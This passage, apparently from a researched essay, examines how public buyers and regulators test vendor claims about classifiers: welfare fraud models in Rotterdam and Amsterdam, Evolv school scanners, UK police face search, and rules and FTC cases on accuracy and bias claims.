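Outsiders could measure the bias only later, when Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data. The city had accidentally left the data in the code behind some charts. The journalists made copies of the whole dataset, changed one characteristic in each copy and compared who ended up above the cut-off. With everything else unchanged, the model was 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. An invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be above the cut-off as an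 invented single Dutch man.

These figures show who gets flagged, but not who gets wrongly flagged. The city withheld the outcomes of its investigations, so the journalists could not calculate a false positive rate for any group. Accenture's claim is false if "unbiased" means that similar people of different backgrounds are equally likely to be investigated, but nobody outside the city can tell whether it is true if "unbiased" means equal error rates.

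The sales pitch for such systems also depends on how much fraud there is. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) notes that consulting firms, which often sell the algorithms, put fraud at nearly 5% of benefit spending, while some national auditors put it between 0.2% and 0.4%. An inflated base rate makes any classifier look better. If 5% of claims were fraudulent, half of those flagged by the "95% accurate" tool in the earlier example would be fraudulent. If 0.3% were, only about 5% of the flagged claims would be.

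### Weapon scanners in American schools

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from everyday objects. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, took action against the company, alleging that it had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, beat metal detectors on speed and accuracy, and cut labour costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, and schools made up half of Evolv's business.

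In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity in response, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's announcement does not define that rate, but it is presumably the share of people without weapons who set off an alarm. Otherwise it would mean that half of all alarms found a weapon, which would be extraordinary in a school. If one student in a school of 1,000 brought a knife one morning, staff would search about 500 students who had no weapon.

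Schools could have discovered this trade-off before signing. A scanner is much easier to test than ShotSpotter, because a staff member can carry a knife through it. If the scanner misses 30% of knives, ten attempts have a 97% chance of exposing at least one miss. Walking a few dozen pupils' ordinary bags through at the same setting would give a rough false positive rate. The FTC's announcement does not mention any school that did this, though some may have.

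In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting designed to catch more knives. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. According to the FTC, these steps made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to improve on. By the time schools received this much more realistic description of the product, they were in multi-year contracts with no right to cancel.

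The proposed settlement required Evolv to tell certain schools that they could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarms or test results. All five FTC commissioners voted for it, but one objected to the cancellation option. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the part of the law the FTC was using allows it to stop unlawful conduct but not to rewrite contracts or refund customers, and that letting schools stop paying does both in effect. She pointed to a unanimous 2021 Supreme Court ruling that had already limited the FTC's power to recover money this way.

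Another commissioner, Andrew Ferguson, disagreed. He reasoned that if Evolv had won the contracts by deception, enforcing them continued the violation, and the FTC could order the company to stop. Holyoak said that without the order, a school that left early could owe Evolv every unpaid fee for the rest of the term. Schools should therefore not count on a regulator to release them from a contract if they didn't negotiate a right to leave early.

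Most schools seem to have stayed with Evolv anyway. *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*, a brief summary from NYU's Tandon engineering school, describes strong customer loyalty and successful weapon detections, but gives no count of the schools that left. The detections are evidence that the scanners catch some weapons, but they don't show how many the scanners miss, which is what the dispute was about. A head teacher who removes a scanner also has to explain the decision to parents, which may be harder than keeping a disappointing product.

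### Face search in the Police National Database

British police use face-search software to identify people in footage from security cameras, phones and doorbells. The software compares a picture with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns possible matches. A trained operator reviews the matches, followed by an investigator. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, buys the software from Cognitec.

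The most prominent reassurances in this case came from the buyer. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. It adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, published the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs. The database contained another picture of the person being searched for in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where anyone the software returned was a false match. The thresholds below are similarity scores for pairs of faces.

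| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all searches | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is unreliable because only about one search for a white woman (0.1%) produced a false match. But the gap between the false match rates for white people (0.04%) and for Black and Asian people (5.5% and 4.0%) is far too large to be chance.

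A high threshold removes the false matches but creates another difference between racial groups. At 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A police force therefore has to choose between risking missed matches, which may leave crimes unsolved, and risking false ones, which can make innocent people suspects.

The laboratory also points out that whom the police search for can affect the list of suspects more than the algorithm's bias does. It modelled searches that matched the ethnic and gender balance of arrests, with a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 29% of the wrong top matches, more than any other group, but they also made up 69% of the arrests. Asian men made up 27% of the wrong matches and only 7% of the arrests, so the software still shifts errors towards minorities.

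Officials knew about some of this for years. Mark Wilding of Liberty Investigates and Daniel Boffey of the Guardian obtained internal police documents, which they describe in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men. In September 2024 police chiefs learned of the laboratory's early findings, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

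The council's documents acknowledge that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but they also describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, the software still found 92% of the people who were in the database, even at the strictest threshold in the table. If real searches had behaved the same way, only about 15 of the 56 searches in every 100 that originally returned leads would have found the right person, and the other 41 would have returned only strangers. Security footage is often much worse than the laboratory's photographs, so the police probably lost more correct matches than this suggests. But the complaints were about the total number of leads, which includes false ones.

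The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office's own figure is that searches find the right person over 99% of the time. Reaching that rate in the laboratory's test would require a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, so forces may be using one in that range. At those thresholds, the rate of false matches differs sharply between groups.

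The public learned of the results in December 2025. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of questions from members of parliament. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

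The government's defence is that people make every decision. The Home Office says that trained staff have always had to review potential matches and look for other evidence, and it has reissued the guidance. It also bought a replacement algorithm that, in independent tests, could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the database. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), officials who oversee police forces, wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

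An absence of reported arrests is weak evidence, because people may never find out that a face search led the police to them. The campaign group Liberty (2026) publicised the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury, who learned about the search only after he complained to Thames Valley Police. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force told him his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But the force denied racial profiling, on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves. This is close to what Green warned about, because the human check let the force acknowledge that the tool may be biased and still defend the arrest.

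The police inspectorate has since found that these checks, which the Home Office had offered as the main protection against a known bias, sometimes fail. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was a lead, not evidence, and that others acted without making enough further enquiries. Inspectors found that officers had relied too heavily on the results in only a small number of cases, so the checks do work some of the time.

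### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than the other buyers to make its model fair. Its welfare department developed Smart Check to select benefit applications for closer review. MIT Technology Review described the project in 2025. The city led the development, so this was only partly a purchase, and no outside company's income depended on a good result.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, compared with Rotterdam's 315, and left out gender, nationality and age. Early tests still showed that it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, probably because it had learned from past investigations. The developers reduced the gap by giving some training cases more weight than others.

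The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did not clearly outperform caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. Amsterdam dropped it that November.

The pilot mattered because the earlier test had been reassuring. Developers had corrected the model on old cases, but the correction did not carry over to new ones. If a vendor had sold the city a finished product after the first round of corrections, it could have truthfully reported that the bias was small. McConvey and colleagues had similar trouble when they adjusted the outputs of their college model.

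### Why the buyers acted differently

| | Claim | Buyer's check | Who found the errors | Buyer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Unbiased outcomes | Accuracy, and bias only later | The city, its auditor and journalists | Changed the inputs, then suspended the model |
| Evolv | Detects all weapons | No known test before purchase | A school after a stabbing, then the FTC | Raised sensitivity, and mostly stayed |
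| Police | Over 99% of matches found, limited bias | Home Office and independent tests | The testers | Raised the threshold, then reversed it |
| Amsterdam | Fair by design | Bias tests and a live pilot | The city | Dropped the model |

If buyers check too little because they believe a tool is objective, showing them its errors should change what they do. Amsterdam fits this explanation well. Rotterdam fits it only partly, because the city kept its model for years despite its modest accuracy. A belief that the software was unbiased can't explain the police chiefs' decision, because they knew about the bias, knew that a higher threshold reduced it, and had already raised the threshold when they reversed the change.

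The chiefs may have believed instead that officers would catch the software's mistakes. That would make a biased list of suspects seem tolerable. According to the Home Office, the police are confident that these safeguards protect the public. Belief in the software could still matter among the investigators who treated matches as evidence, and the inspectors' findings suggest that some of them trusted it more than their chiefs had reason to.

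Workload is a poor explanation for the police reversal. A lower threshold produces more possible matches for officers to review, so overworked staff should have welcomed the higher one. Workload could explain why some investigators then skipped the further enquiries. In schools, workload would favour fewer alerts, because every false alarm takes up staff time at the door. A school that can't afford more staff therefore has a reason to lower the sensitivity and accept more missed knives.

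Sunk cost, the reluctance to give up something because one has already paid for it, does not explain the reversal either, because the police could keep the software at either threshold. Sunk cost may help explain why the Home Office kept old software for so long. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec had cut its false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, from 1.9% to 0.5% between a 2018 update and a 2024 version. But neglect could also explain the delay. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it before they abandoned it. Amsterdam and Rotterdam also abandoned their models, despite having invested years of work in them.

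Sunk cost doesn't account for how much people relied on each tool. Nobody in Amsterdam had yet organised their work around Smart Check, so dropping it took nothing away from caseworkers. British police had been able to search faces in the database for about a decade, and forces described the higher threshold as the loss of "a once effective tactic". This is a reason to test early, because a bad result is easier to act on before anyone depends on the product.

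Political pressure fits the police case better. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test alongside plans to greatly increase face searching. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, in 2025 the police inspectorate, which later criticised how officers used the results, urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and check images against the database before closing any investigation. That advice came after the reversal, so it cannot have caused it, but it gave police chiefs little encouragement to return to the higher threshold. In the Netherlands, the childcare benefits scandal had made discrimination by a welfare algorithm politically dangerous, which gave both cities a strong reason to stop.

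This explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome. It becomes more useful if it predicts something in advance, for example that buyers correct the errors that hurt them most. A police force notices a lost lead within days, but a person whom the software wrongly suggests may never know to complain. In the Dutch cities, the scandal had shown that officials could lose their jobs over wrongful suspicion. If this is right, telling a buyer the error rate will change little unless a regulator, a court or the press also makes the neglected errors hurt the buyer. The British government seems to have accepted part of the argument. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a law on police face search and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

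Objectivity claims may still have affected buyers at the start of a purchase. Belief in the vendor's pitch would explain why Rotterdam's script went unused and why the schools apparently never carried a knife through a scanner, but so would being busy and having no testing plan. The police case shows that belief doesn't fully explain weak oversight, but it concerns what happened after the tests, when a vendor's claims had much less influence.

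### Which purchases become public

These four purchases attracted journalists and regulators, so they are not a fair sample of public purchases. If, for example, 100 of 1,000 purchases went badly, and the public heard about half of those but only one in fifty of the rest, it would know of 50 failures and 18 successes. Failures would make up 74% of the known cases, even though the true rate was 10%.

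The publicly documented cases do not always involve the worst buyers. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries and chose Rotterdam because it was the only city, out of dozens, willing to share its code. Cities that refused may have had better models, or worse ones they wanted to hide. Amsterdam's case is public partly because the city let reporters examine a project it had already abandoned. Buyers that test a product, find it poor and quietly decline to sign may have the most effective oversight, but they leave journalists almost no evidence of it.

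## Rules that require error rates, and penalties for unsupported claims

Governments have tried two ways of making claims about classifiers more reliable. Some rules require someone to measure a tool's errors before an institution relies on it. Deception law lets regulators penalise vendors later for advertising claims they cannot support.

The measurement rules differ mainly in who does the measuring. In the European Union, vendors will have to disclose their own accuracy figures. Virginia set a minimum score on a test that a federal agency runs. Washington State, the US federal government and Canada tell public bodies to test the tool themselves. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, an independent auditor calculates the figures and the employer publishes them.

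### Disclosing a figure

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, decide who is eligible for public benefits or help the police. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider, normally the vendor, must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

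Neither article names a measure or sets a minimum. The vendor of the fraud tool in the earlier example could declare 95% accuracy without mentioning that most of the tool's flags are wrong. That number would still be more useful to the buyer than a phrase like "high accuracy", because a regulator could punish the vendor for inventing it.

These duties have not started. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028. The Act also treats an organisation as the provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. A city in Rotterdam's position might therefore have to write the accuracy statement itself, with no separate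 buyer to question it.

Public bodies that want an accuracy figure sooner can ask for it in the contract. The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, turn the Act's requirements into contract terms, including stated accuracy levels and a right to audit. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and the parties have to decide which accuracy figures to fill in. Jennifer, the privacy manager in the American interviews, said her department lacked the knowledge to make that decision.

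New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by the city department that enforces the law, they must complete a "bias audit" within a year before using the tool and notify candidates about it. An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

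impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool shortlists 25% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.80. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but there is no minimum passing ratio. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. It is not an error rate, because it doesn't show whether the tool rejected good candidates or did so more often in one group. An employer could publish excellent audit results for a tool that nobody had tested for accuracy, or even for one that shortlisted people at random.

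The city's rules also let an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit of other employers' data. An employer that has used the tool may rely on an audit of data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own. Suppose ten employers each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. The tool selects 20% of each group at nine of them, but 20% of the men and 10% of the women at the tenth. The impact ratio for women is 0.95 in the pooled data but 0.50 at the tenth employer.

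*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the choice of measures among the problems with these audits. Their company sells software for complying with the law, so they have a financial interest in the subject, but also experience doing the calculations.

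### A minimum score on an outside test

From 2022, Virginia let its police use face recognition only if the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, had evaluated the algorithm. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets, and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to give the state's purchasing division new NIST results every year, and the division could not approve an algorithm that fell short.

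This spared each police department from judging vendors' statistics and kept vendors from choosing a flattering measure. But a true positive rate doesn't measure false positives. Under a rule that required only a 98% true positive rate, the British police software would fail at a threshold of 0.85, where the National Physical Laboratory found almost no false matches, and pass at 0.70, where about a third of searches for people outside the database produced a false match.

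The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), the purchasing division's instructions to police, accepted an algorithm if it scored 98% on five datasets in NIST's one-to-one test or on three in its one-to-many test. A one-to-one test checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate, but police usually search a whole database. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and the comparisons are independent, a search of a million strangers' photographs has a 63% chance of returning at least one false match.

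The directive's list of approved algorithms cites one-to-many test results with a threshold of zero. At that setting the software always returns its best candidate, however weak the resemblance, so every search for someone who is not in the database produces a wrong name. That may be acceptable if officers treat the results only as leads, and Virginia forbade police to use a match as grounds for a warrant. The requirement for minimal variation between groups could also have excluded the most biased algorithms, although the statute did not define "minimal".

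A score also applies to only one version of an algorithm. The Virginia State Police reported that their vendor's software updated automatically during routine maintenance, and the version they listed changed from RankOne-014 in their 2022 report to RankOne-015 in their 2024 report. The directive told departments to confirm with the vendor that they were using the approved version, so this check depended on the vendor's word.

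Virginia's reporting requirement produced very little information about police use of face recognition. The state had approved 15 algorithms by August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. However, no police department reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. When officials surveyed departments, three of the 154 in the analysis said they had used it. Two had withheld their data to protect investigations, as the law allowed, and one did not know that it had to report. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) therefore makes no recommendations on accuracy or bias.

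Surveyed departments that had never considered the technology mostly cited a lack of money or staff, or gave no particular reason. Only eight of the 202 reasons they gave concerned difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting guide, so the survey doesn't support blaming the strict rules for the low use.

The 98% condition no longer applies. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the 2022 act among those expiring in 2026, and the act ended on 1 July. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now bans buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it, so a vendor can no longer qualify by passing a test alone.

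### Tests by the buyer

Washington State's face recognition law, in force since July 2021, comes closer to requiring a local test. Before using the technology, a state or local agency must publish an accountability report that covers false matches and explains how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. If the software will help make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing or criminal justice, the agency must first test it in operational conditions. This should expose problems with blurred footage or local lighting that would not show up in a laboratory score.

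The agency must also require its vendor to provide technical access for independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. If a test finds a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to produce and implement a plan to reduce it. The vendor can keep its design secret, which is a sensible compromise because McConvey and colleagues were able to measure group differences without examining the inner workings of their college model. But access is useful only if someone has the money and a suitable set of photographs to run the tests, and the law does not make anyone responsible for running them.

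Two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 govern how US federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and buy it (M-25-22). A later memo, M-26-04, deals with language models. M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, roughly meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, agencies must run tests that reflect its expected real-world use, and they must monitor it afterward. If the vendor withholds the model and data, the agency can still submit cases and examine the outputs.

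Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to high-impact systems, and must stop using any system that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the memo sets no maximum error rate. M-25-22 extends the same requirements to contracts, so an agency should negotiate access for testing and monitoring before it signs. That would address the problem in the seven American cities, where staff often could not test a system until they had agreed to pay for it.

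Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019 and was revised in 2025. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties such as outside review. Before launch, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias. After launch, it must monitor results and publish information on how well the system works. It must also keep the right to access and test proprietary software. A department that fails to comply faces internal management measures, but the directive sets no penalty for the vendor.

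| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Measure and data | When | If the duty is not met | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Vendor, to the organisation using the system | Accuracy measures and test data that the vendor chooses | With the product | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU model clauses | Vendor, to the buyer | Whatever the parties write in | During the contract | Remedies under the contract | Available, voluntary |
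| Virginia | Vendor, to the state purchasing division | 98% true positives and minimal group variation, on NIST data | Before approval, then yearly | No approval | Ended 1 July 2026 |
| Washington State | Agency, to the public and its legislative body | False matches and group differences, with a test in operational conditions for some uses | Before use | For unfair differences, a vendor plan within 90 days | In force |
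| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer, to the public | Impact ratio, on past applicants or test data | Within a year before use | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation | In force, poorly enforced |
| US memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Federal agency, mainly in its own records | Measures the agency chooses, under realistic conditions | Before use, then continuing | Stop using the system, unless waived | In force |
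| Canada's directive | Federal department, to the public | Bias tests and monitored results, on the department's system | Before launch, then continuing | Internal management measures | In force |

Only testing by the buyer measures errors on the buyer's own cases, so it is the best way to address the base-rate problem. It is also the easiest design for an institution to carry out badly, because the people running the test usually want the purchase to go ahead.

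### What employers did when New York required audits

Local Law 144 has been studied more than the other rules. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. A broader search had found 116 by early November 2024, still very few for a city with so many employers.

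We cannot tell from these counts how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which is true, so Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

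An employer with a poor impact ratio has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. Publishing the ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while the first fine for not publishing it is at most $500. The published audits are therefore likely to show better ratios than the tools in use have overall. A company shopping for hiring software should be wary of treating those audits as a fair sample.

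The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, where the city had found one. The city has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so compliance may improve.

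This evidence covers whether employers publish audits, but not what buyers do after reading them, which is the more important question here. The nearest evidence is the AI FactSheet, which vendors filled in voluntarily but often without including any performance results. The two cases suggest that a disclosure rule needs to specify a measure and have someone check that it is reported. Neither case shows whether a buyer who received a good error rate would use it.

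Public agencies have the even more basic problem of knowing what tools they have. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a second state audit, which found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI systems. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report published in March listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That increase could reflect better reporting or more tools.

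### "Zero gender or racial bias"

Public test results were useful in a case about IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, California, that had ignored its own results. IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers, integrators and other large customers. Its parent company built the software into home security panels that let residents in by scanning their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision's website made claims such as "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The company also told trade customers in presentations that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

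The Federal Trade Commission, which also brought the Evolv case, enforces a US ban on deceptive business practices. It first asks what a reasonable customer would take a claim to mean. The claim is deceptive if that meaning is false, or if the seller lacked adequate evidence for it when making the claim. So the commission only had to show that IntelliVision could not support its promise, not that its software was biased. This makes the vendor responsible for testing.

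The FTC's December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleged that the company had no tests to support its claims of "zero bias" and top-ranking accuracy. NIST's published results for algorithms that IntelliVision submitted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 showed that error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. In December 2023, none of the company's algorithms were among NIST's 100 best at recognising two pictures of the same person. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that an algorithm from 2022 ranked 74th and 95th in two of NIST's database-search categories.

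The claim of "millions of faces" was also exaggerated. According to the complaint, IntelliVision trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. Variants can help software handle a new angle or poor light, but they add no new people, so they can't fix a shortage of people from some groups, which was the concern the claim was meant to dispel. The company also said that photographs and videos could not fool its system, without enough testing to support that claim.

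NIST's results were free on a public website while IntelliVision was making these claims. A manufacturer could have compared them with the sales presentation in an afternoon, without running a test or asking the vendor for anything. It is unclear from the complaint whether any customer did. If some looked and bought the software anyway, they may have cared more about price or thought the differences too small to matter in a home. If none looked, the lack of skill and bargaining power that city officials described is a poor excuse for electronics manufacturers.

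Andrew Ferguson, then one of five FTC commissioners and now the agency's chairman, addressed the ambiguity of "bias" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He declined to say that unbiased software must have equal false positive and false negative rates. Other definitions might consider the developers' intentions or whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world. But because IntelliVision had not said which definition it meant, the law required it to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

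Requiring vendors to define their claims of objectivity addresses the vagueness that makes such claims useful to them, but it leaves a loophole. A vendor could advertise "no racial bias, because race is not an input", which may be true of software that makes far more mistakes about one race than another. A buyer would have to notice that the definition excludes error rates.

Vendors can also avoid penalties by making vaguer claims. US law generally treats vague praise such as "world-class" as sales talk that needs no proof. If a regulator punishes claims of "zero bias" but not claims of "responsible AI", vendors have a reason to prefer the second phrase. Buyers would then hear fewer false promises, but also fewer claims they could test.

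The FTC finalized the order in January 2025 by a unanimous vote. It bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company also may not claim effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias unless it has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing", according to the FTC. Each violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

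### An accuracy of 98%, or 53%

The order against Workado concerned the company's claim that its classifier was 98% accurate at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) says that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing material. In tests on AI-generated text outside academia, the classifier was around 53% accurate.

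The regulator's 53% figure is ambiguous. If the test used only AI-written texts, as that description suggests, 53% is the share that the tool caught, and it doesn't measure how often the tool mistook human writing for AI writing. But the FTC's press announcement gives 53% as the accuracy on "general-purpose content", which sounds like a mixture of human and AI writing. On an even mixture, 53% would be barely better than chance.

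On either reading, a customer could have discovered the gap by testing the tool on 20 recent marketing texts of known origin, in the proportions they expected to submit. A tool that is right 53% of the time has only about one chance in 2,000 of correctly classifying at least 18 of the 20, so this test could have shown that the 98% figure did not apply to their texts.

The final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about effectiveness when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. The company must also email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The proposed order also required Workado to describe the evidence for each claim on its website within a day of making the claim. That requirement would have helped future buyers more than the other terms, but it is not in the commission's summary of the final order.

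Neither order gives a buyer the error rate on its own cases. In the IntelliVision complaint, the commission said that error rates differed between groups but did not give the rates, so a manufacturer that has already installed the software still has to look them up or run a test. The orders also bind only the companies named in them, and they come late. IntelliVision had been making its claims for about six years before the commission acted.

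Some of Evolv's school customers received a right to cancel their contracts, but the terms the FTC announced for its IntelliVision order contain no comparable right. Buyers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so a public agency that wants its money back is in a much stronger position if its contract includes the promised error rate and the method of measuring it.

### Enforcement since 2025

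The change of administration in January 2025 narrowed the FTC's work on AI but did not end it. In its AI Action Plan, the government told the commission to review earlier investigations and orders and to seek changes to any that unduly burdened innovation. DiResta (2026) calls what followed a "dual approach" in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The commission has retreated from cases about what an AI product might enable people to do, but it still pursues companies that make false statements about what their products can do.

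In December 2025 the commission set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. It reasoned that possible misuse did not make the product itself deceptive. The Workado order stayed in place because it concerned the company's own claims. The IntelliVision order should stay in place for the same reason, particularly since Ferguson voted for it, but the plan's instruction to review old orders also covers it.

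Businesses that buy AI still have some protection. In 2026 the FTC acted against Cox Media Group and two smaller companies over an advertising service called "Active Listening". The FTC alleged that they told customers the service used conversations picked up by people's devices, when it consisted of email lists sold at a markup. DLA Piper (2026) sees the case as further proof that the commission will act to protect businesses as well as individuals. Another proposed order, against Air AI and its operators, includes an $18 million judgment over claims made to entrepreneurs and small businesses.

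The cases DiResta describes are mostly about earnings, invented features and the accuracy of a text detector. None concerns a claim that a product is unbiased or involves a classifier sold to a public agency. Enforcement has continued, but it is less clear that a vendor promising a welfare office "unbiased outcomes" has much reason to expect the FTC to take action.

In July 2026 the commission also proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. DiResta explains that a company could break the law by misrepresenting how likely errors are, or by secretly designing a system to pursue aims other than the accuracy its users expect, though a wrong output would not necessarily be deceptive. The part about misrepresenting errors could help buyers of classifiers, because it directly covers misleading error rates.

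The second part is much more contentious. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order about developers who alter a model's outputs to comply with state laws. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The commission can check a text detector against documents of known origin without settling any political question, but it would often have to settle one to decide whether a chatbot's answer on a disputed subject is "accurate."

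## Language models sold as neutral

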